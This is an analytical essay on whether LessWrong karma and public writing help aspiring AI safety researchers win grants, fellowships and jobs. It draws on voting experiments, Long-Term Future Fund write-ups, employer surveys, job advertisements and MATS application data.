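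Familiarity with authors could be the most important difference. In Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, positive herding varied with whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, read the results as friends stepping in to counteract false downvotes. An unlucky downvote would therefore hurt a stranger's first post on LessWrong more than a post by a well-known author, who has many people who might counteract it.

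None of these experiments tested weighted votes. The false vote was always worth one point, whereas a LessWrong veteran can add ten with a single vote. Suppose a reader thinks a comment is equally likely to be good or bad, and that ordinary voters judge correctly 60% of the time and veterans 75%. Ten independent upvotes from ordinary voters should raise the reader's confidence that the comment is good to 98%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5. One upvote from a veteran should raise it only to 75%. Both comments display a score of 10, so a reader may mistake one veteran's vote for the agreement of ten people.

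Weighting could also reduce herding. It makes a careless newcomer less able to start a run of votes, and if veterans do judge better, more of the runs that start will favour good comments. Which effect is larger depends on how often veterans vote early and how much the displayed score sways them. The forums have voting records that could be used to find out.

### Whether extra readers lead to jobs

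A high score is useful to a job seeker only if being seen helps. The best evidence that visibility can help comes from the market for new economics PhDs. For *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) created an account to tweet about the main papers of candidates looking for work in 2022–23. They chose some candidates at random and asked a well-known economist in the same subfield to share each one's tweet. Eighty economists took part, with a median of 13,450 followers, and they shared 88% of the tweets they were asked to.

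Of 519 candidates, 417 later reported how their job search had gone. A "flyout" is an invitation to visit an employer and give a talk, normally the last stage before an offer.

| Outcome | Average without sharing | Difference for candidates chosen for sharing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 899 | +3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Likes | 3.9 | +11.8 | 8.4 to 15.2 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | +1.2 | −1.0 to 3.45 |
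| Flyouts | 5.4 | +1.05 | 0.06 to 2.04 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.05 to 0.87 |

Views rose by 441% and flyouts by about 20%. The sharing had no clear effect on interviews, possibly because many employers had already chosen whom to interview when it began.

The gain in flyouts is less secure than the paper's title suggests. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Candidates chosen for sharing were also slightly more likely to report their results, and when Qiu and colleagues allowed for the bias this could cause, the range of possible effects on flyouts included zero. For tenure-track jobs, which most candidates strongly preferred, neither flyouts nor offers rose significantly. By the final survey, 92% of each group had a job, and the two groups didn't differ detectably in salary or satisfaction. The extra attention seems to have given candidates more choice but not to have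 increased the share who found jobs.

Women gained more than that average. Those chosen for sharing received 0.9 more offers than other women, who averaged three, while sharing had no significant effect for the remaining candidates. Women tend to promote their own papers less on social media, so they may have had more to gain. But women were a subgroup of a modest sample, and underrepresented candidates as a whole did not benefit significantly more than others.

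Candidates whose tweets were assigned to highly cited economists to share got 2.1 more flyouts than those assigned to less cited ones. A larger following did not help, and candidates assigned to economists with fewer followers got more interviews. Rousseau (2026), in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, suggested that recruiters could infer from a share how close a candidate's work was to that of a professor they already knew. That is useful to a department with hundreds of applications and little time.

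This makes the experiment hard to use as evidence for karma. Karma brings a post more readers but doesn't show them who voted for it, and reach seemed to matter least in the experiment. A closer equivalent is a respected alignment researcher recommending a newcomer's post by name, or a member promoting it to the Alignment Forum. The economists also had degrees and reference letters in their files before anyone shared a tweet. A recommendation might do more for an AI safety applicant who has neither, but it might equally do less, because in a small field the people hiring may already have read the post or met its author.

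The experiment would be hard to repeat in AI safety because it needs so many people. Even with about 400 candidates, Qiu and colleagues could barely detect an effect of one extra flyout per candidate. They also faced strong criticism in 2024 from people who thought that promoting some candidates at random must harm the others. They replied that economics departments leave posts unfilled every year, so better information can produce more hires in total. That argument would not apply to a fund with a fixed budget and more good applicants than it can pay.

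### Citations and shared papers

The only evidence on AI research itself is a comparison of similar papers, without random assignment. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two X accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly post new AI papers to large audiences. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for similar papers that AK did not share. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The ratios are about 1.7 and 2.6, compared with the "2-3 times" given in the paper's abstract.

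Weissburg and colleagues matched 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki with other papers. Each match came from the same venue and year, had a similar title and abstract, and had authors with similar citation records. To check whether the pairs were similar in quality, they compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs that had them and found no significant difference. But AK and Komatsuzaki presumably share papers they expect people to find exciting, and some of those would have collected more citations anyway.

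The paper tries to remove this bias by using review scores as an outcome that a tweet should not affect:

effect = (gap in high citations between shared and unshared papers) − (gap in high review scores between them)

Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half. If, hypothetically, they had also been 4 points more likely to have above-average review scores, the corrected effect would be 15 points. The actual corrected estimates were smaller than the raw ones but stayed above zero. The method assumes that whatever attracts AK to a paper raises its review scores as much as its citations. A publicity campaign by a famous laboratory could break that assumption by bringing a paper both a tweet and citations without raising its review scores.

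A randomised trial in biology suggests a smaller effect. Qiu and colleagues report that papers which science communicators promoted on Twitter received 12% more citations over three years, a difference too small for the trial to distinguish from chance. AI researchers use X more heavily than biologists do, so tweets may well matter more in AI. Even so, some of the gap between 12% and 70% probably arises because people choose to tweet papers that would have been cited more anyway. Citation counts also miss some of the influence of forum posts, because a LessWrong post can influence a research agenda without anyone citing it in a paper.

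### What people do once they have the job

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has a reputation score that resembles karma. If people answer questions partly to impress employers, they should answer fewer after finding a job. But a new job also leaves less free time for any activity on the site, so Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020), in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, compared activity that raises a user's reputation with activity that does not. They found that reputation-building activity fell by 23.7% after a new job, more than the other kind did. They also found evidence against other explanations, including a mismatch between users' skills and the questions on the site.

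Nobody assigned these jobs at random, so the result depends on the assumption that the two kinds of activity differ only in their effect on reputation. That assumption would be harder to defend on an AI safety forum. Post histories there are public, so someone could repeat the analysis, but a researcher who joins an AI company may stop publishing ideas because of confidentiality while still commenting. Their post history would then look the same as that of someone who had written only to get hired.

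Even on Stack Overflow, the fall in activity is evidence about what programmers wanted from their reputation, but they could have been wrong about whether employers looked at it.

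## What grantmakers' published reasons show

Grantmakers have sometimes published their reasons for funding someone, most fully in the early years of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). In April 2019 the fund recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, and the manager most excited about each one usually wrote its justification (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The grants still had to pass legal and practical checks, and the fund's payout page, *April 2019* (2019), lists 21 grantees and $875,150.

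Some of the justifications are unusually frank. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also headed the LessWrong team, apologised that his would be hard to follow. He thought he could have given tidier arguments for some grants, but he wanted to explain what had actually driven his decisions. He may still have been wrong about his own reasons.

### Two ways to get $30,000

The fund recommended $30,000 so that Alex Turner, who later proposed hiding early karma on LessWrong, could spend more time on alignment research. Turner was then a third-year PhD student in computer science who taught to pay the bills. Habryka's case for the grant began with Turner's activity on LessWrong, where Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked readers what to study, and started on open problems long before finishing the reading that people usually consider necessary. Turner's posts then set out a new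 way to limit an AI system's side effects, so that a system told to make paperclips might stop at a few thousand. Turner had recently worked on this subject with DeepMind's safety team.

Habryka thought this kind of research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, and various researchers he had spoken to agreed. But others whose judgement he trusted were excited about it, and he called their support a necessary part of the grant. Without it, he would probably have recommended less money or none. He had read Turner's work closely and admired Turner's approach, but he still wanted other people to vouch for the results.

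Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. All three were doing independent "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague ideas about AI safety clear enough to reason about. Zhu described their plans and backgrounds and justified each recommendation in nearly the same way, saying that the research looked promising and that every conversation with the applicant taught Zhu a lot about AI safety. Srinivasan had been chief technology officer of a company that he and Zhu founded. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also recommended Girardo, and MIRI staff were going to assess the work of all three.

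Repeated conversations can be better evidence than a post. Zhu could interrupt, change the problem and see whether the other person kept up. But an outsider can't check what Zhu heard, and an equally capable person who had never met Zhu couldn't benefit from such evidence.

Trusted people's opinions also influenced other grants in the April report. Shahar Avin's $40,000 grant for research on AI strategy was based partly on recommendations from several people the managers trusted. Lucius Caviola's $50,000 grant for a postdoc at Harvard was based partly on one trusted academic's good impression of him. Such endorsements weren't always essential. Habryka didn't know Mikhail Yagudin, who wanted $28,000 to give books to mathematics olympiad contestants, and had received no strong endorsement of Yagudin's team. He called this the weakest link in the argument but recommended the grant anyway, because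 experienced groups were helping and not much could go wrong. A grantmaker can more easily take that chance on a plan to hand out books than on a year of theoretical research.

### When public writing tipped a decision

Public writing mattered most in the case of David Manheim, who received $30,000 later in 2019 to study how governments and companies might behave as AI systems become more powerful. In the fund's August 2019 report, Habryka said he had low expectations of international relations as a field and wasn't excited about the project, but recommended the grant because he trusted Manheim's judgement. Habryka's evidence included Manheim's doctorate from the RAND Corporation, a co-written paper, work with two research teams, a strong forecasting record, and interesting posts and comments on LessWrong and elsewhere. He added that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant without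 Manheim's record of public discussion, and would hesitate to fund him again if that discussion stopped.

Habryka valued Manheim's openness because it let other people engage with the ideas, which is a different reason from the one in Spence's model of signalling. Much of the work on biological risks was secret, and Habryka worried that people in that field were adopting one another's conclusions without hearing the arguments. Someone who argues in public is easier to correct. A manager who thinks this way gives grantees a reason to keep posting after they have proved their ability. Such a manager will also be warier of people whose employers forbid publication, however able they are.

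Writing also helped others in that round. Jess Whittlestone's blog was one of Habryka's main reasons for being excited about a $75,080 grant for AI policy research, although other managers were keener and he might not have made the grant alone. Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, received $10,000 after co-writing a paper that Habryka considered the second most important piece of alignment writing of the previous year. The paper also appeared as a series of blog posts, which Habryka found much more accessible. Habryka didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed.

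Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg had written consistently good material on LessWrong and a blog for several years, and received $13,500 to try writing fiction about existential risk. Habryka had also seen Dixon-Luinenburg organise events, and knew that former coworkers had given strong reviews. Another consideration, unrelated to reputation, was that nobody else had applied to write such fiction. Habryka warned that he often funded a project because he wanted that kind of project to exist and few were available, so an LTFF grant didn't always mean that he thought the project excellent.

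Zhu again relied on personal acquaintance in making recommendations. Zhu disclosed that one grantee was a housemate at the time of the grant, that the head of a grantee company was a friend and former housemate, and that a third grantee had been a friend since university. Habryka provided a separate assessment of the first grantee.

The evidence that forum writing influenced grants therefore comes mainly from one manager, who ran LessWrong. Ben Pace, a colleague there, helped him draft his write-ups. Someone who has spent years building a site where strangers can show their ability is unusually likely to read and trust what they post there. Manheim's grant shows that a public record can be decisive when such a reader considers a grant. A manager who seldom opened the site would have had to learn of the same record from someone else.

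### Why few grantees were active online

A reader of both reports noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers in them seemed to have little or no online presence. The only exceptions the reader knew of were Turner and Manheim. If given the money, the reader would have funded people who wrote interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong, and named five, including John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes and Evan Hubinger. The reader wondered whether such people weren't applying, or whether the managers had privately found candidates who were better or had better credentials. The reader also thought the managers might be easier to persuade offline, or might not follow online discussions closely.

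A fund manager answered that they were most excited about applicants who contributed actively online, but that relatively few had applied. Some of the grants had come from Zhu's networking with people interested in alignment, which selected for slightly different things.

If so, the small number of grantees who posted is weak evidence of whether posting helped. Suppose that 100 people apply and four of them post regularly. The fund accepts two of those four and 19 of the other 96. Regular posters then make up fewer than one in ten of the 21 grantees, even though half of them got a grant and only about a fifth of the other applicants did. A fund that ignored forum writing could end up with the same 21 grantees if more posters applied. To tell the two cases apart, a reader would need to know how many posters the fund rejected, but the reports covered only the people it chose.

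One of the five people the reader had named gave another explanation. They had applied once, without much effort and before they had any public posts, and the fund had turned them down. They were about to apply seriously but still had no references, because they didn't know many people in the research community. They posted partly to get feedback that other researchers could get from coworkers, and guessed that online contributors might be slightly more isolated than average for the same reason, though they didn't think the effect was large. But Turner's grant had needed endorsements as well as posts, and the people who most need posts to make up for a lack of contacts are the least likely to have a trusted researcher who can vouch for them. Posting would help them most if such a researcher noticed their work before they applied.

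Another commenter said that most alignment researchers rarely or never posted on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The commenter thought people at private research retreats or institutes were better on average than those who post on LessWrong, but gave no figures. They also expected that any bias Habryka had would favour applicants who liked using LessWrong. The reader had estimated that only 10 to 20 people seriously wanted to do alignment work, weren't already paid for it and stayed off the forums, and asked whether there were many more. Hubinger, one of the five online contributors, was later a manager of the fund for a time.

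### More applications and shorter explanations

A grant can also be the reason someone has public work to show. In a December 2020 question session held by the Long-Term Future Fund, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, said employers avoid risky hires because firing people tends to harm morale. If the fund pays a risky candidate to work independently for a while, the candidate has a more substantial portfolio to show an employer. Someone comparing grantees with rejected applicants a year later might therefore find more public work among the grantees, even if the fund had ignored writing when it chose them.

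Gleave said the fund was happy to renew grants if people were making strong progress and working alone was still their best option. Turner was among those it funded again, by which time it had more than a promising set of posts to judge. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout page lists another $30,000 for Turner's work on side effects.

Newcomers could get money without any record in AI safety. One manager told a physicist that paying a smart person to test their fit for the field was a really good use of money. The manager would check whether the applicant's earlier work was impressive in its own field, look at credentials and references, and give a lot of weight to the proposal and a conversation with the applicant. The same manager had rejected some ambitious projects because the applicant had neither a track record in the area nor a reference the manager trusted to judge ability accurately.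 Read literally, this means that either one might have changed the decision. An applicant without the right contacts can still build a track record alone by producing good public work.

Detailed explanations soon became rarer. Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups* (2020) that the managers lacked the time to write as much about those grants as they had in earlier rounds. The long reports had also drawn lengthy arguments, and one admirer of the April report worried that having to defend 14 detailed write-ups against commenters who were sometimes downright rude would discourage Habryka from writing more.

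The fund then grew quickly. In 2020, it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, stopped requiring detailed reports and let grantees keep their grants out of the public record. The fund published a database instead, but its short entries don't explain how a manager chose between two applicants. The database also leaves out private grants, so if people who avoid publicity also tend to avoid posting, it will overstate how common online visibility was among grantees.

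The managers also discussed applications less with one another. In another question session, Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one manager said that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications before the chair checked the result, while another said that two or three people usually evaluated each one. Bergal described a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". A former manager had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. With so few people looking at an application, the outcome could depend heavily on which manager received it and whether that manager already knew the applicant's name.

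Sometimes none of the managers could see for themselves why a project would matter much, but the applicant had done useful work before or had an endorsement from someone who had. The managers differed over how much weight to give this kind of reputation. One wanted to make it easier to enter alignment research without joining the effective altruism or rationalist communities, because many academics who might contribute found those communities off-putting. Relying heavily on LessWrong posts would make that harder.

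Applicants learned little about this from their own results, because the fund rarely gave feedback to people it rejected and gave only limited feedback to those it accepted. Someone who spent 40 hours on a post to support an application might never find out whether a manager had read it. Rejected applicants could have published accounts of their experience, but some may have worried about annoying a funder they would need again.

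### When one admirer is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on a changing group of recommenders to assess organisations. One of them published a long account of a round that gave away $9.6 million. For each organisation, every recommender estimated the value of the first dollar, the amount of money it could use, and how fast the value of extra money would fall between those two points. Software then went through the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to the organisation that recommender thought would benefit most, until it had allocated all the money.

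An organisation can therefore do well without broad approval. Suppose six recommenders each have an independent 20% chance of being excited about its work. The chance that at least one is excited is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, while the chance that a majority are is less than 2%. Karma more closely reflects broad approval, so a strange research plan that excites only one recommender might get low karma on a forum and still raise money here.

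In that round, though, the recommender thought there was more money than good places to put it, so an organisation mostly had to look better than nothing to at least one person, even if nobody admired it. Their advice on getting money included being legible, which meant fitting an existing story about how work does good, and associating with insiders without creating clear conflicts of interest. They stressed that this was what worked, whatever they would have preferred. In their model, recommenders judged an application partly by whether they knew the applicant.

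A public LessWrong post may still not be legible in this recommender's sense, because a busy person can find an unfamiliar argument harder to make sense of than a conventional plan from a familiar group. The recommender reported that most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruism (EA) branding, although the fund had no formal connection to the movement. The recommender had deep disagreements with EA and might have been quick to notice insider advantages, but praised the other recommenders' care and honesty. The account covers grants to organisations in a year when money was plentiful, so an individual applying in a leaner year might need much stronger support.

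### References, regrantors and AI company staff

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told applicants to two of its fellowship programmes that it had no explicit referral system but did consider what their references said. A critic of AI governance funding argued that the major AI safety funders judged most governance applications informally, without written scoring rubrics, and that friendly relations with researchers could subtly bias the funders. The critic sent a draft to the five largest institutional donors and reported that none of their corrections changed this central point. Without a rubric, outsiders can't tell whether a good post helps an application slightly or is the reason someone reads the application carefully.

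Coefficient's judgement may come to guide more people's money. It now has separate funds for subjects such as AI safety that other donors can join, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Under Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees*, "regrantors" selected for their expertise recommend grants and can write a proposal on the recipient's behalf. A regrantor who admires someone's posts therefore doesn't have to wait for that person to apply, which could help with the LTFF's shortage of applications from active posters but would help the regrantor's friends just as much.

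Staff at AI companies could soon be giving far more than any of these funds. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* (2026), written by a philanthropy adviser, predicts that more than $37 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI staff could be available for donation the following year. Some staff told the adviser they were already getting up to 20 cold emails a week from charities and wealth managers. The adviser urged charities to become "legibly excellent" instead, by earning high ratings from evaluators the staff already trust, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

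The adviser used another forum user's definition of legibility. That user's examples included a clear plan, a quantified track record, a credential the funder recognises and a warm introduction from someone in the funder's network, but not public writing. A stranger can't check a warm introduction, so "legible" here partly means known to someone in the funder's network.

One commenter objected that this amounted to telling newcomers to prove themselves to existing gatekeepers, and said they had raised money by contacting donors cold. They also pointed out that the adviser was promoting an advisory business. The adviser conceded that the approach did not help fundraisers without access, and that an intermediary's case for intermediaries was "at best convenient", but still thought cold emails were very unlikely to work.

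The adviser's recent work for AI company donors has mostly involved large gifts to global health, so the advice is a poor guide to how an Anthropic engineer might choose an alignment researcher to support. The engineer knows much more about alignment than about malaria, and may already have read the researcher's posts.

### Whether any funder uses karma

No funder appears to have said publicly that it uses karma totals to choose grantees. Habryka would have been the most likely to do so, since he helped run the site that awards karma, but when he explained his grants in 2019, he wrote about textbook reviews, papers, blog posts and habits of public argument.

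Habryka was also wary of evidence that applicants could manufacture. He wrote that when a system offers rewards and can be gamed, people will reliably game it, though not necessarily consciously. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who applied in August 2019, had published about 60 client testimonials, none of which mentioned anything negative. Habryka gave them little weight because an unbiased sample would have contained some complaints. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to write to the fund anonymously. Bye still received $23,000. Unlike her testimonials, a karma total includes negative judgments in the form of other people's downvotes, though applicants can inflate it too.

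A fund that considered karma would have good reason not to say so, since applicants could then tailor themselves to it. In the 2023 session, a manager said that the LTFF's openness probably made it easier for applicants to do this with its criteria, and called this a conscious trade-off. Funders' silence is therefore only weak evidence that they ignore karma. Votes may also have determined which posts a manager saw, and the manager would be unlikely to mention that in a write-up.

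The LTFF's old applications could help settle this. EA Funds could look up applicants' karma when they applied, then check whether, among people with similarly strong proposals and references, those with more karma got grants more often. Only the LTFF has records of the applicants it rejected, and it is closing.

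## What employers say about public writing

Employers rarely explain why they hired a particular person. Several organisations have asked them about hiring in general, and the employers disagree about how much public writing matters.

In 2025, 38 people running organisations that work on AI safety answered a survey by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The survey covered what sort of people they would hire in the coming years, how candidates could gain the right skills, and which qualities were hardest to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, respondents strongly emphasised working in public, whether by writing posts and comments, making videos or demonstrating useful software. Employers need to know that a candidate can do the work and is energetic and reasonable, and public work is one of the best ways to show this.

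80,000 Hours didn't publish how many of the 38 respondents gave this advice, or whether they valued a good post above a place on a fellowship. The respondents ran whole organisations, though Barnes (2025) calls them hiring managers in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, and in a larger organisation somebody else may read the applications. They were also advising job seekers in general, and publishing is easy to recommend because anyone can start at any time. They had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI, and few people could become any of these by blogging.

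MATS, a fellowship that places aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, got a different answer. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about how programmes like MATS could better prepare people for jobs. MATS reported that the strongest evidence in hiring was having worked with the candidate or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which was far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. The write-up doesn't mention blog posts.

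The reason was a shortage of supervisors. An organisation with plenty of money can still take on only as many juniors as its senior researchers can supervise, so it wants people who need little help from the start. Publications and posts don't show how much help their authors needed.

Both sets of employers could be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good hire is worth 1 to an organisation and a bad one is worth −2, because a senior researcher loses months to supervision. Hiring someone is then worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds likely to be good. Hiring an unknown applicant with a 30% chance of being good has an expected value of 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1. An impressive post might raise the chance to 50%, which makes the applicant worth interviewing, but the expected value of hiring them is still −0.5. A trusted reference that raises the chance to 80% brings the value to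 +0.4. Someone could therefore need a post to get onto a fellowship and a reference from the fellowship to get a job.

One EA Forum user pointed out that an employer who can't verify anyone's ability may hire nobody. On this view, a candidate whose ability is visible can fill a job that would have stayed empty, rather than take one from another candidate.

MATS has an interest in finding that employers want people whom a mentor has watched at work. But the interviewees also complained that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Teichman described the result as a synthesis of impressions, and interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work.

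BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI, spoke with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers mainly need people who can lead work independently and have a strong track record, built over years or through a few impressive projects. The example profiles suggest that the right kind of record depends on the job. The research lead has publications and collaborations, the policy lead has worked with government and turned technical research into clear memos, and only the communications lead needs a public profile that shows good work. These profiles are illustrations that combine several organisations' answers, so they can't show how any one employer ranks candidates. BlueDot also promotes its own course, saying that employers regard it as a strong sign of motivation.

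In late April 2026, someone who had recently started working on recruitment into AI safety collected every document they could find on the field's hiring needs, going back about three years. They found almost nothing public and up to date about governance organisations. Their list of useful governance skills included writing memos and explaining technical issues to non-experts, but it did not include having a public profile. For operations and other generalist jobs, personal connections seemed the most promising way in. They warned that much of the material came from a few prolific sources, particularly MATS.

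80,000 Hours, MATS and BlueDot asked employers what they valued, but none of the three compared the answers with who those employers had recently hired. The field is small, so they may have spoken to some of the same people, and any agreement between them is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### What a post can do for an applicant

Few employers have time to read every applicant's posts. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. Estimates of how long employers spend on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At five minutes each, 670 applications would take about 56 hours to screen, and reading one 20-minute post by each applicant would take another 223 hours. A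 link to a post is therefore unlikely to help much in the first round unless the screener has already read the post.

A post can also prompt employers to approach its writer before the writer applies. One researcher applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Various people and organisations had asked this researcher to apply for a job or help with a project, and almost all of them cited a particular blog post as the reason. This is better evidence than most success stories because the employers themselves gave the reason. The researcher was also doing a PhD in machine learning, so the post was not their only qualification.

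Once an employer is considering a candidate, a post can serve as a writing sample. One EA Forum user thought the forum had helped them get research internships. They had commented on the organisations' research posts and submitted their own posts as samples. The comments under a post can also show how the author responds when a stranger finds a mistake, which an ordinary sample doesn't. But the employer can't see how long the post took to write or how much a friend improved it.

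Posts also start conversations, sometimes by accident. Another forum user got writing and career advice on a call with someone who had commented on one of their posts, and later asked the same person for advice on a project. In *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong*, someone who joined the LessWrong team recalled finding a bug while writing an earlier post. Their bug report led to a short exchange with a team member about remote work and how the organisation hired. The exchange had nothing to do with the post's quality, but they would not have found the bug without writing the post.

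Finally, public writing can replace a missing credential. Apollo's founder compared two hypothetical candidates for an interpretability job. Both have a decent background in machine learning and good project ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code and a report. Three months is short compared with the roughly five years of education both have, but the employer can inspect the project. The employer also learns something about the candidate's persistence and whether they enjoy the work, because they finished the project and then applied to do more of the same.

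Public writing can also help career changers show that they care about AI risk. BlueDot's hiring managers wanted candidates who could explain from their own perspective why the work mattered. Two years of dated posts about this are harder to produce at the last minute than a paragraph in an application.

Several accounts show the limits of writing. One interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had been applying for months while regularly writing about the subject. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes getting a first policy job through volunteering. The job required event-planning experience, and a contact from the volunteer work got in touch to suggest it. Success stories are also easier to find than failures, because people with jobs are more willing to explain how they got them. In the economics job-market experiment, extra attention did not make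 candidates more likely to get a job.

### Modest karma and a professional reputation

Useful writing doesn't always get high karma. One LessWrong user complained about this with a list of invented posts and scores. In the list, an allegory about shooting at a target gets 500 points, while a post reporting that the author has hit the target gets 40 points and the comment "thanks. cool." The user argued that readers hold concrete work to a much higher standard than general discussion.

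A writer of literature reviews replied that their reviews that reached no clear conclusion usually got 40 to 70 karma. The writer had got much more karma for making a big claim, and much more again for retracting it. People still often asked them to do literature reviews, and the writer assumed that the boring posts nobody commented on had helped build their reputation.

An employer who read this writer's posts in order of karma would have started with the claims that turned out to be wrong. Someone who needs a literature review is more likely to be reassured by a writer who reads many papers and admits that they don't settle the question.

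The writer only guessed at what brought in the requests, whereas Apollo's founder heard the reason from the people who got in touch. The case suggests that a post can help its author professionally without being very popular. But a score of 40 to 70 still reflects some attention, so the case doesn't show that a post with three points would do the same.

Other users thought the original complaint was partly an illusion, because many general posts fail too and nobody remembers them. One user thought decent concrete posts tended to get about 50 points even with no comments. Another thought broad essays have more potential voters, as community posts do on the EA Forum. A third said someone who really had hit the target might be rewarded with a job instead of karma.

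### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements are better evidence than general advice because employers have to use them to choose people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) contains the clearest request for public work. It advertised jobs on a team that studies whether people can still reliably test and monitor AI models. Applicants needed a track record of good, relevant work, and the advertisement listed blog posts alongside technical publications and "other publicly visible contributions". The requirement applied to both engineers and scientists, and a blog could help someone with no papers meet it. Candidates could still face a screening call, a technical assessment and three more interviews.

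Google DeepMind's safety team asked for less. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) strongly encouraged applicants to send a note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and another on why they wanted to join. They did not mention public writing. They said it was especially hard to tell from a CV alone whether someone shared the team's concern about extreme risks, so applicants without relevant jobs should explain their motives. After reading the CV and note, the team relied on several rounds of interviews.

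Other employers look for qualities that public writing can show, but don't ask for such writing. In *(Senior) Research Fellow* (2025), Forethought wanted clear writing, along with either original research or a record of becoming obsessed with a project and doing it well. The organisation, which studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, also offered £10,000 to anyone whose recommendation led it to a senior researcher it would not otherwise have hired, and £5,000 for a more junior one. A reader could earn this reward by recommending a stranger whose posts they admired.

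Redwood Research, which works to reduce risks from rogue AI systems, takes fellows through MATS. It looks for people who are quick at experiments, good with numbers, and "thoughtful and articulate about AI safety", according to MATS's *Redwood Research*. Forum posts could be evidence of that last quality, but they are much less useful for judging how quick someone is at experiments. In *Research Lead* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI said that publications were useful, but that what counted in the job was whether AI companies and governments changed what they did.

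These five employers aren't a representative sample. There may also be few openings for newcomers, however good their public writing is. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, judging by the job title or a stated minimum of two years' experience or less. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Organisations also fill many jobs through their networks without advertising them, and already being known would help most with those.

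### Why some employers discount writing

Employers who say they want an online presence may not know what they mean by it. In interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one person who matches candidates with organisations said that clients had asked them to screen for taste, judgment and "unique online presence", with no shared definition of these. A candidate with ten years of product experience had heard that they should show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. When criteria are this vague, a manager can easily prefer writing that sounds like what people in the field already say. Five of those interviewed about hiring described questions about a candidate's values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, including its events and vocabulary. Regular forum users would find such questions easier, whether or not they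 were better at the job.

Some managers trust a work test much more than a CV. One researcher who selects fellows for MATS gives applicants a ten-hour task, and described the difference between what the task and a CV reveal as "night and day". The researcher accepts many people who look mediocre on paper and rejects many who look good. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

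Language models have given employers another reason for doubt. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be authentic, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. In one experiment, raters could tell whether a person or a machine had written an application statement only 59% of the time, so managers can't rely on spotting machine text.

Public writing can count against an applicant. A grant applicant who had waited weeks for a reply published a post and said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had only polished it. The person replying for the funding platform refused to give feedback on mainly AI-generated work, and added that the detector Pangram had flagged the applicant's entire latest comment as AI-generated.

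Employers accept some uses of AI in hiring. Farquhar and Shah allowed unlimited help from coding agents in their engineering interviews, and expected most candidates who didn't use them to fail. But they wanted the application note written in simple, blunt language, and warned that its human reader was "made sad by jargon and empty phrases". The AI Security Institute let applicants use AI as long as everything they said was true and came from their own experience.

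### What predicted success in a large fellowship

MATS has compared applicants' submissions with their outcomes, which none of the employer surveys did. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme (MATS, 2026). A language model screened and scored the applications, about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers. A fellowship isn't a job, but it is one of the main ways into research jobs.

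People whose MATS applications contained more apparently machine-written text did slightly worse. In MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, the amount of such text predicted whether any mentor ranked an applicant, with an AUC of about 0.57. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have less detected text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the measure were useless. The analysis doesn't show whether reviewers disliked the text or the applications were weaker anyway.

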